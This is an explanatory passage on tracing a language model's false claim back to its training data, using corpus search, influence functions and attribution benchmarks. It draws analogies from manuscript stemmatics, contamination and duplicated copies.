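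The companies could run such a search themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the index takes up 52 terabytes. But the index only has to be built once, and building it takes little computing compared with training a leading model.

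Outsiders who don't have a company's help can search a large sample of the web instead. Barmina and colleagues describe a study by Michael Aerni and others that compared chatbots' answers with 10 terabytes of web text. For some models, up to 15% of the output consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the sample. The true overlap with the training data could be higher, because the sample can't include everything the models learned from. Such a search is less conclusive for a single false claim. Finding "2,914 metres" on a page in Common Crawl would show that a developer could have trained on it, but the developer may have filtered the page out, or the model may have learned the figure from a licensed book or a private set of quiz questions.

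## Estimating which training examples changed the answer

A search can show that a training document contains the false length of the Harnby tunnel, but not that the document made the model repeat it. For that, researchers need the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the answer would change if they retrained the model without the document. Influence functions estimate this effect from the already trained model.

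### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions come from statistics, where Frank Hampel described them in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from what happens when one training example is given slightly more or less weight.

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is a measure of how badly the model predicts example $z$. If one example gets a small amount of extra weight, $\epsilon$, training minimises

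$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, while $\epsilon = -1/n$ amounts to removing the example, because the extra term cancels its share of the average.

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Changing $\epsilon$ upsets the balance, and the weights have to move to restore it. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how far they move:

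$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained weights and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A single example can't move the weights far in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because that would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ therefore shrinks the example's estimated effect in those directions.

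A tracer wants to know how the movement affects a query $z'$, such as a sentence that gives the false length. By the chain rule, that means multiplying by the query's own gradient. Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ turns the minus sign into a plus, and dropping the constant $1/n$ leaves the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla\mathcal{L}(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

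The training gradient, on the right, describes how $z$ pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, and the query gradient measures how much that change affects the answer to the query.

A positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on the query, so $z$ supported the answer, and a negative score means the opposite. Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example rather than removing it. The examples that most supported the answer therefore have the most negative scores under that formula, so it helps to check a new tool's convention before reading its ranking.

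### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, the average of eight statements about the tunnel. Six assert that it is 2,914 metres long and count as 1, and two deny it and count as 0. The weight is therefore 0.75, which can stand for the model's confidence in the claim. The average minimises the total of the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ over the statements, where $z$ is a statement's value. For each statement, the gradient of this loss is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1.

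For an assertion, the gradient is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The formula predicts that removing one assertion will change the weight by −0.25/8, or −0.031. Retraining on the remaining seven statements gives a weight of 5/7, or 0.714, so the true change is −0.036. The estimate is slightly too small because the formula treats a complete removal as a tiny adjustment. In this model the exact change is −0.25/7, and the error from dividing by eight instead of seven would be negligible with a billion statements.

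The influence scores in the last column use an assertion of the claim as the query.

| Statement removed | Estimated change in the weight | True change | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion | −0.031 | −0.036 | 0.0625 |
| A denial | +0.094 | +0.107 | −0.1875 |

Removing a denial has three times the effect of removing an assertion, because the denials are further from the average.

All six assertions have the same score. One could be the sentence from the 1978 newsletter and the other five copies of it, but the calculation doesn't include dates or any record of who copied whom. If the newsletter never entered the training data, it has no score. Influence functions can therefore help find what caused an answer, but they can't show where a claim originated or how it spread.

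### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. The larger of the two model sizes that Sindlinger and colleagues used is tiny by current standards, but it has 356 million weights, so its full Hessian would have more than $10^{17}$ entries.

Researchers first compress the gradients with a random projection, as Wu and colleagues did with their lists of embeddings. The methods then differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

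Plain gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian. It gives a training example a high score if the example's gradient points in the same direction as the query's. GradSim needs far less computation than the other methods, but it doesn't correct for gradient directions shared by many documents, such as those for common words and sentence patterns.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It reduces the weight of directions that recur across many examples, especially those that dominate the queries. If every query has the form "The birthplace of X is Y", this should lower the scores of documents that share only the wording.

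K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the curvature of each layer separately, using two small tables, one for the values entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 18 million in total. To get this saving, K-FAC treats the inputs and the gradients as statistically independent, which is only roughly true. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the error with another pass through the training data, but it made almost no difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

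Their versions of all three methods also scale every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few examples with huge gradients would appear near the top of every ranking. As a result, the score no longer reflects the size of an effect. In the eight-statement model, every assertion would score 1 and every denial −1, although removing a denial changes the weight three times as much as removing an assertion.

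The theory has deeper problems. The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers normally stop well before that, and the usual mathematical repairs change what the score estimates. The leave-one-out effect is itself uncertain, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random numbers. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do. Someone tracing a false claim needs that prediction, so researchers need to test the methods against models they have actually retrained.

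### What the highest-ranked sentences contain

The early results on large models were mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in 2023. They examined the most influential examples and concluded that surface features, rather than meaning, drove most of the scores. In 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

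Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving documents that state a fact, even though BM25 uses no information from the model. BM25 is the keyword formula behind OLMoTrace's ranking. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

The documents that state a fact aren't always the ones that taught it to the model, so losing to BM25 doesn't prove that TrackStar failed. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing the relevant sentences and retraining the models.

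Their facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model ranks an average of about 32 possible answers for each of three wordings of a fact, and gets credit only if the right answer comes first all three times. The team trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They kept only the facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences of the training text, since a model could hardly have learned the others.

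For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named just one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions. Then they trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Sentences removed | 891,011 (0.61%) | 2,349,171 (1.20%) |
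| Accuracy with all sentences | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Learned facts that the new model got wrong | 52 of 113 | 261 of 659 |
| Facts that only the new model got right | 30 | 158 |

The new models lost 46% and 40% of the facts that the original models had learned, but accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points because they got other facts right that the originals had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so Prague could rank first.

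Even so, more than half of the learned facts survived the removal. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences because they used an unusual form of a name, and many sentences about very common entities remained. A model can also pick the correct answer from a list because that name is the most familiar, which couldn't happen with an open question about a tunnel's length.

The researchers then tested the attribution methods on the 52 and 261 facts that the new models had lost, where the removed sentences must have mattered. For each fact, they ranked the removed sentences together with a sample of five million others. They ranked each sentence by the difference between its influence scores for the correct statement ("Paris is in France") and a wrong version ("Paris is in Germany"), which should cancel whatever the two statements have in common.

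A sentence counted as a hit if it named both entities. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its ten highest-ranked sentences were hits for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. Ten sentences picked at random from five million would rarely include even one hit, so the scores do carry information. But even some of the hits wouldn't help a tracer, because a sentence can name Paris and France without saying how they are connected.

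With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", and most of these named a correct entity. Scaling the gradients to the same length probably pushed the fragments up the ranking, because a name has far more weight in a four-word fragment than in a long sentence. Other sentences repeated the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", but with a different answer or no relevant name.

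BM25 trailed the influence methods on facts in this comparison, but the subtraction puts it at a disadvantage. The two statements about Paris differ in one word, so after subtraction BM25 searches for little more than "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, while the influence methods gave fairly similar rankings for facts with or without the subtraction. Someone tracing a false claim would use BM25 without the subtraction, searching for the false sentence as it stands.

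In the same study, facts were harder than most of the grammar. The researchers also removed sentences with certain grammatical patterns, and for phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while BM25 scored 100% because it can match the word directly.

All of these models used the GPT-2 design from 2019, and the team trained each one with a single random seed. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about a thousand times as much text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work suggests that influence functions find more abstract similarities in larger models. That might help a tracer find paraphrases of a false claim, but it could also return more documents with no obvious connection to the claim.

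### When an influential sentence doesn't contain the claim

The sentences that named only one entity could be errors of the method, or they may have helped the model learn the fact. Dai and colleagues examined a similar question for 15 grammatical patterns, using small models trained on Wikipedia. They set aside every sentence that their filters matched to a pattern, then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences.

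For all 15 patterns and all five models, accuracy on the pattern fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest also caused a smaller drop. Influence functions can therefore find text that shaped a model's behaviour and that a keyword search would miss.

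The same may not hold for facts. A model can learn that "adults" goes with "themselves" from thousands of loosely related sentences, but it can learn an arbitrary number such as "2,914" only from text that contains it. Indirect evidence could still make the model more likely to state the number. Dai and colleagues also averaged each query over at least 300 pairs of sentences, which smooths out a lot of noise. Someone tracing a false claim has only one claim, though averaging over different wordings of it would help a little.

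### Tests on invented and altered facts

Researchers can be surer which training documents taught a model a fact if they invent the fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model about made-up computer functions, each of which always returns the same value, and arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. No earlier text could have contained these facts. The team then asked the model about each one in a format that the training documents never used, and measured how many of the true source documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

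When each function had only one document, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources and EK-FAC found 70%. Most of the other gradient methods failed. TRAK and EK-FAC both did worse when several documents taught the same fact, and TRAK's score fell to almost zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions. BM25 did well throughout, because an invented function name is an ideal keyword. A misspelled surname would help BM25 in the same way, but most false claims consist of ordinary words.

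Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the loss function. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, the standard loss is $-\log p$. They compared its gradient with that of another loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose the model has learned the false length so well that it gives "2,914" a probability of 99% when it processes the travel company's listing. The token's gradient under the standard loss is then 1% of its gradient under the log-odds version, compared with half for a token with a probability of 50%. The higher the probability the model gives the false figure, the less the figure contributes to the listing's score. Averaging over the other words in the listing reduces its contribution further.

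The team therefore switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult setting, a simple gradient method then found 100% of the sources, up from 1%. Six methods gained 35 to 72 percentage points on average across all settings.

The researchers also ran a removal test on a separate set of facts, deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With the log-odds loss, the drop in TRAK's test grew from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, using both changes increased it from 30% to 46%. This is better evidence than the search results because it shows that removing the documents affected the model's answers. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, so it may help mainly with documents in which a few words state the whole fact. All the answers in the invented-fact tests were single tokens, and the model learned them in fine-tuning,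 where they had far less competition than in a pretraining corpus.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing these methods on false claims. They took documents that supported true facts and consistently replaced a name with a related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the documents together taught a coherent falsehood. They then checked how many of the supporting documents appeared in each method's top 50.

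| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Gradient similarity, without scaling to equal length | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | Not tested |

BM25 came last in all but one comparison, where the unscaled gradients of the largest model did worse. Jiao and colleagues designed the substitutions to reduce the overlap in wording between question and source, which removed the advantage BM25 had in earlier tests. They also report that removing the documents found by attribution methods and then retraining changed the models' predictions the most.

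Comparing the model's internal states did as well as gradient similarity on the largest model. Comparing internal states only finds documents that the model processes in a similar way to the query, and doesn't estimate the effect of training. A high score on a test like this one is therefore weak evidence that a method measures causes.

BM25 does well when the question and the source share distinctive words and badly when they don't, so its results are less contradictory than they seem. Someone tracing a false claim that people copied word for word could reasonably start with BM25, which takes almost no compute. Gradient methods are more useful when the model's answer and its source use different words.

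Perhaps no study has yet applied influence estimates to a false claim that people copied by accident and a model then learned in pretraining. Such a claim would be harder to trace than the altered facts in *DATE-LM*, because the training text would probably also include the correct version, pages debunking the false one, and pages that mention both. *DataDignity* (2026), which tests attribution on fabricated documents, cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, "not a definitive causal claim". The same caution applies to a ranking of real web pages.

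### Asking about a pattern instead of a sentence

An influence score depends on the exact query, so wording the false claim differently may change the ranking of training examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query with a concept, represented by a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. The method estimates which training examples made that direction more active by using the gradient of this activity in the formula instead of the query's loss gradient.

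Researchers compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Half of each fine-tuning set was harmless, and the other half was dangerous medical advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics or extreme opinions. The researchers removed the examples that each method ranked highest, trained the models again and had another language model rate how malicious the answers were. The rating fell more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions.

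A faster version measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 20 minutes for the full method, and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

This would be a poor way to trace a false claim about the length of a tunnel, because a model is unlikely to have a separate direction for one wrong number. It could be more useful when a false claim belongs to a larger pattern. If a model repeated several of the Pravda network's stories, a researcher could look for training examples that encouraged the network's general slant. The result would explain the model's tendency to repeat such stories, but someone would still have to find the source of each one.

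Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measure how training on the answer changes the model's loss on the training texts, instead of the reverse. They briefly train one copy of the model to make its own answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. The influence formula gives some reason to expect this to work, since swapping the answer and the training example leaves the score unchanged.

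To compare methods, the researchers gave a small model trained on Wikipedia one more step of training on each method's top-ranked texts and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. With one text, the probability changed by 159% for BM25, 134% for the reverse method, 4% for TrackStar and 2% for a random text. With ten texts, it changed by 78% for the reverse method, 57% for BM25 and about 9% for both TrackStar and random texts.

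TrackStar's failure here is hard to reconcile with Sindlinger and colleagues' study, where it did best on facts. One difference is that Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adjusts for the queries. Their measure also rewards any text that changes the answer when the model trains on it now, and a near-copy of the answer will do that whether or not the model originally learned from it. They also checked the reverse method by full retraining, and it did best, but this check covered only four passages of literary text.

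### Whether the methods agree

If two methods picked the same documents, a tracer could have more confidence in both. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on 100 prompts and a sample of 100,000 training documents. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1, so the overlap was far greater than chance, but 89 of the 100 documents still differed. When the researchers used plain gradients instead of EK-FAC, the lists shared only about one document.

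Agreement between BM25 and influence scores varied by prompt, from almost complete to none. About 34% of BM25's top 100 documents were among the 1,000 most influential, and 28% of the 100 most influential were in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence scores to rank them.

Using BM25 to shortlist documents for EK-FAC is attractive because it would save computation. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 graphics processors. At that rate, scoring all 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix for a single prompt would take more than three years, even with the small model tested. Storing compressed gradients would let many prompts share much of that computation. But a shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 documents would leave out 72 of the 100 that EK-FAC ranks as most influential. The omitted documents would include any source that expressed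 the claim in different words, which is the kind a tracer most needs an influence method to find.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven models and five kinds of task. The four families of methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. For each pair of methods, the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used embeddings and the other used shared words.

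These patterns hardly changed across models, so they probably reflect what the methods measure rather than a quirk of one experiment. Agreement between two gradient methods should therefore count as little more evidence than a result from one, as with two manuscripts copied from the same source. A document that both BM25 and a gradient method rank highly is a better candidate, because the two methods rely on different information.

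Schoenegger and Roth also point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their case. In a dispute over whose website misinformed a model, it would therefore help if both sides agreed on the method before seeing any rankings.

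## Both methods on one claim, and what mixed sources do to them

Suppose the false length of the Harnby tunnel spread further than in the earlier examples. In this version, the page that first put the figure online had no other mistakes and went offline before any crawler saved it. Forty copies reached a training corpus. Thirty give the wrong opening year, and the other ten misspell the engineer's surname. A model trained on the corpus gives the tunnel's length as 2,914 metres.

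A tracer could compare the pages' errors, search the corpus, or estimate how much each page influenced the answer.

| | Shared errors | Corpus search | Influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The wording of the 40 pages | The corpus and the words "2,914 metres" | The model's weights, its answer and the text of the pages |
| Result | A family tree with a lost source above two groups | A list of pages | A score for each page |
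| Direction of copying | Yes, if the tracer can tell which readings are original | Only if the corpus has reliable dates | No |
| Origin | The latest source that all 40 pages share | No | No |
| Route | Yes, as far as the corpus | Only the last step | No |
| Cause | No | No | An estimate |

The tracer has to find the pages before comparing them. The pages' errors then separate them into two families. Each family has an error that the other lacks, so neither can descend from the other, and both must go back to a lost page with the false length, the right year and the right surname. But this family tree would look the same if the developer had left all 40 pages out of training, so it can't show that any of them affected the model.

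Influence estimates connect the pages to the answer, but they don't connect the pages to one another. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, likewise separates the history of how a synthetic training item was generated from the history of how it affected a model. In experiments on models for tabular data, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) also found that an example's association with a source and its effect under retraining are related but distinct.

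### Why removing one copy changes so little

With 40 copies, removing one page may change almost nothing, even if the copies together are the whole reason for the model's mistake. An invented curve illustrates the problem. Suppose a model trained on $n$ copies of the claim repeats it with probability

$$P(n) = 1 - e^{-n/10}$$

| Pages removed | Copies left | Chance of repeating the claim | Drop |
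|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.982 | |
| One page | 39 | 0.980 | 0.002 |
| The family of ten | 30 | 0.950 | 0.031 |
| The family of thirty | 10 | 0.632 | 0.350 |
| Both families | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |

A drop of 0.002 would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary difference between two training runs. Removing the family of thirty has about six times the effect of 30 separate removals added together. The effects of removing each family separately add up to 0.381, but removing both lowers the chance by 0.982, because the model can learn the claim from either family alone. So there is no obviously correct way to divide the responsibility between them.

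Real models follow other curves. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that when a standard model was trained on repeated book excerpts, the amount it could reproduce grew logarithmically with repetition and then levelled off. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the chance that Ai2's OLMo recalled it. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of copies adds the same amount of recall. Going from 40 copies to 10 therefore loses the gain from two doublings, while removing one page of the 40 loses about a twenty-seventh of the gain from one.

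Small models can have a much steeper curve. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024), they memorised 10% of the passages repeated 15 times, nearly 70% of those repeated 20 times and 93% of those repeated 25 times. If the Harnby claim behaved like this, removing the family of ten would change little, because 30 copies would still be more than enough. Removing the family of thirty would leave too few copies for the model to learn the claim reliably. So the two families could share responsibility or divide it very unequally, depending on a curve that the tracer probably doesn't know.

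*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of duplication by training 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique, and the other 500 were 100 sets of five near-copies, in which four of the five answers had one token replaced at random. Including a unique record in training lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much better, scoring 0.36 for similarity to the original answer, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones. Judged only by single removals, the best-memorised answers would appear to depend least on their sources.

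The same scores can also reveal duplication. The most influential training example had about nine times the influence of the second for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. So if the top page for the Harnby answer barely outscores the next 29, the tracer has a reason to look for a family of copies.

Duplication also makes the sources harder to find. In tests on invented facts by Yu and colleagues, before they changed the loss function, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 cut TRAK's success rate from about 90% to under 10%, and EK-FAC's from 70% to 45%. The documents stated each fact in different words, so deleting near-copies would not have solved the problem. The problem may be worse in larger models, because *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, differently worded duplicates produce the same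 gradients. For such a model, a thorough paraphrase of a Harnby page may amount to another copy, even if no program that compares wording would put it in the family.

### Using the stemma to choose what to remove

A tracer could remove about a trillion groups from a set of 40 pages, and retraining a large model even once is expensive. A stemma narrows the choice to groups of pages that share a source. If every junction in the tree splits two ways, there are only 39 such groups, and the two main families are the obvious ones to try first.

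Removing one of these groups also has a historical meaning that removing an arbitrary set of pages doesn't. On the invented curve, removing any 30 copies has the same effect, but the family of thirty descends from the page whose writer first got the year wrong, so removing it approximates what would have happened if nobody had written that page. Removing all 40 surviving copies does the same for the lost page at the top of the tree, which has no influence score of its own.

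The approximation has flaws. If the first page with the wrong year had never existed, some of its copyists might have taken the false length from the other family. Deleting whole pages also removes everything else on them. It would be better to delete only the sentences that state the length, then compare the result with that of deleting the same number of unrelated sentences.

Retraining may still take too much computation, and the usual shortcut is to add up the individual influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this shortcut on simple classifiers in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they constructed 1,700 groups of similar or influential examples, each making up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and compared the predicted effects with the results of retraining. The predictions ranked the groups very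 well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. Ranking this accurate would be enough to place the family of thirty above the family of ten, but Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which the pattern fails, and their classifiers were far simpler than a language model.

A sum of individual scores can't represent overlap between examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, therefore add a second term:

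$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S$$

Here $S$ is the group, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the model's answer. Removing any one example in the group would shift the weights, and $u_S$ is the sum of those shifts, apart from the factor $1/N$. The first term is the ordinary sum of scores. The second uses $H_f$, the curvature of $f$, and splits into one contribution for each pair of examples. Where $f$ curves upwards, two examples that push the weights in similar directions, as near-copies do, contribute positively.

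On the invented curve, the ordinary sum predicts a drop of 0.055 for the family of thirty. The second term adds 0.082, for a total of 0.137, which is closer to the true drop of 0.350 but still well under half of it. A curvature correction works best for moderate changes, and removing three-quarters of the copies is a large change.

In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimate tracked the results of retraining much better than the ordinary sum did, but the models were small classifiers. Heo and colleagues did use a language model, but to choose useful training examples rather than to predict the effect of removing them. Koh and colleagues grouped examples by shared features, clusters, classes and influence scores. Grouping examples by copying history seems a natural next step, but apparently nobody has tried it.

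### Scribes with more than one source

So far, each Harnby page has had a single source. Paul Maas considered contamination, the use of several sources, a serious threat to his method. In 1937 he wrote that nobody had yet found a remedy for it, and by the 1957 edition he had removed the word "yet".

Tuomas Heikkilä, who compares the two versions in Roelli's handbook, thinks contamination is much more common than most scholars realise. He cites an estimate that 19% of the manuscripts of Dante's *Divine Comedy* are contaminated in some way, and suspects the true figure is considerably higher because contamination is often hard to detect.

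Successive contamination, in which a scribe copies one part of a text from one source and the next part from another, is the easier kind to detect. A fifteenth-century manuscript in Trier contains the life and miracles of St Symeon. Just after a note marking the end of the life, the handwriting changes and a new gathering of leaves begins. Heikkilä drew separate trees for the text before and after this point, and the manuscript had different close relatives in each.

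Separate trees can also reveal a change of source when the handwriting offers no clue. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* credits Christopher Howe and colleagues with using them this way in 2001. Howe and others later used a statistical test from molecular biology to find where the rate of differences between two manuscripts changes most sharply. In the *Dyūtaparvan*, a Sanskrit text, the test placed one change of source at character 3,735.

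A web page that took its history section from one site and its visitor information from another could be divided in the same way, but a single sentence about a tunnel is too short for this.

Simultaneous contamination is harder, because the scribe combines sources throughout the text. Typically, somebody checks a copy against a second manuscript and writes the differences in the margin, and the next scribe copies them into the text. Some Bible copyists didn't need a second manuscript, because they could correct the text from memory.

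Suppose another Harnby page combines the two families, with 1 marking an error:

| | Surname | Opening year |
|---|---|---|
| Family of ten | 1 | 0 |
| Family of thirty | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed page | 1 | 1 |

The mixed page matches one family on the surname and the other on the year. A parsimony program would place it between them, with only two changes, and report no conflict. Quentin's rule would also put it in the middle. Someone who didn't know the correct surname and year could easily take it for the ancestor of both families, when it descends from both. Manuscript editors make this mistake too, and Heikkilä warns that it can be catastrophic for the tree.

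A tracer who knows the correct surname and year can expose the problem by adding them as a row. All four combinations of 0 and 1 then occur, which is the same sign of conflict that cast doubt on the railway detail.

A phylogenetic network can represent the conflict. Programs such as NeighborNet start from distances, as neighbour joining does, but draw a box where the evidence supports two incompatible groupings. Here the box would be a square, with the correct text and the mixed page at opposite corners and the two families at the others. The square would look the same if the correct text and the mixed page changed places, so it doesn't show which came first. The same square would also appear if the surname error arose twice in one family. Heikkilä concludes that networks have prompted scholars to think about contamination but haven't brought a breakthrough.

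Tests on texts whose copying history is known are slightly more encouraging. In the *Heinrichi* family, which Roos and Heikkilä used in their comparison, four of the available copies have more than one source. The two best programs put all four near the right relatives, though neither can show a second source. The same programs misplaced the only mixed copy in *Notre besoin*.

Editors often draw a tree of main sources and add dashed lines for secondary ones. In this graph, each copy has exactly one main source and any number of secondary ones, all older than the copy. The graph preserves the order of events, which a network loses, and it can include a lost page that contributed only a few readings. But the number of possible graphs grows quickly. For ten texts in a known order, a given tree leaves room for 36 secondary links. There are 7,806 ways to add between one and three of them, and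 nearly 69 billion ways to add any number. The graph is a good way to record mixture that a scholar has already found, but the scholar needs another way to find the extra links. If the evidence suggests only two or three, the problem may still be manageable.

### Why a model is an extreme case

A language model mixes its sources far more thoroughly than any scribe. Training adjusts the same weights in response to every document, so no part of a model comes from one source as the first part of the Trier text does. When the model writes its sentence about Harnby, the number may come from the 40 pages, but the grammar and the usual form of a sentence about a tunnel come from a great many other texts. Drawing separate trees for separate passages won't separate these sources. The closest comparison is a scribe who quotes the Bible from memory, except that the model has only its memory unless it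 can search the web.

A graph with one main source for each text doesn't suit a model's answer either, because no single document supplies most of it. The graph works better for models, since a fine-tuned model has one parent that supplied its starting weights. But it can still fail for models. Developers sometimes merge models by combining their weights, and an equal merger of two models has no main parent. TRACE-Edge excludes merged models for this reason. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, so the new model can acquire the other's false claims without inheriting any of its weights. Synthetic training data can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

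Testing one pair of models at a time avoids having to choose a single parent, so a merged model could match both of its parents. *Stemma* selects multiple-choice questions to which a source model gives stable but unusual wrong answers, then checks whether a second model gives the same ones. Across 770 pairs, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. However, a match doesn't show whether a particular false claim passed between the two models.

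Post-training datasets have several parents as well. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started with 83 widely used datasets and used AI agents to search their documentation for the earlier datasets that went into them. Repeating this for each dataset found produced 430 datasets and 971 links. In a tree, each dataset would have at most one parent, so there could be at most 429 links. More than half of the 971 links therefore lead to a second or later parent. The true number of links is probably higher, because the agents could find only documented sources.

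Some of these datasets contain material that their makers did not knowingly include. Caco-1.3M contained about 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, all inherited from upstream datasets. A quiz question with the wrong tunnel length could spread the same way, and could reach a dataset by several paths at once. Li and colleagues found that 46% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant because it included both a dataset and a larger collection that already contained it. Two copies of the quiz question in such a dataset would not be evidence that two people had written it.

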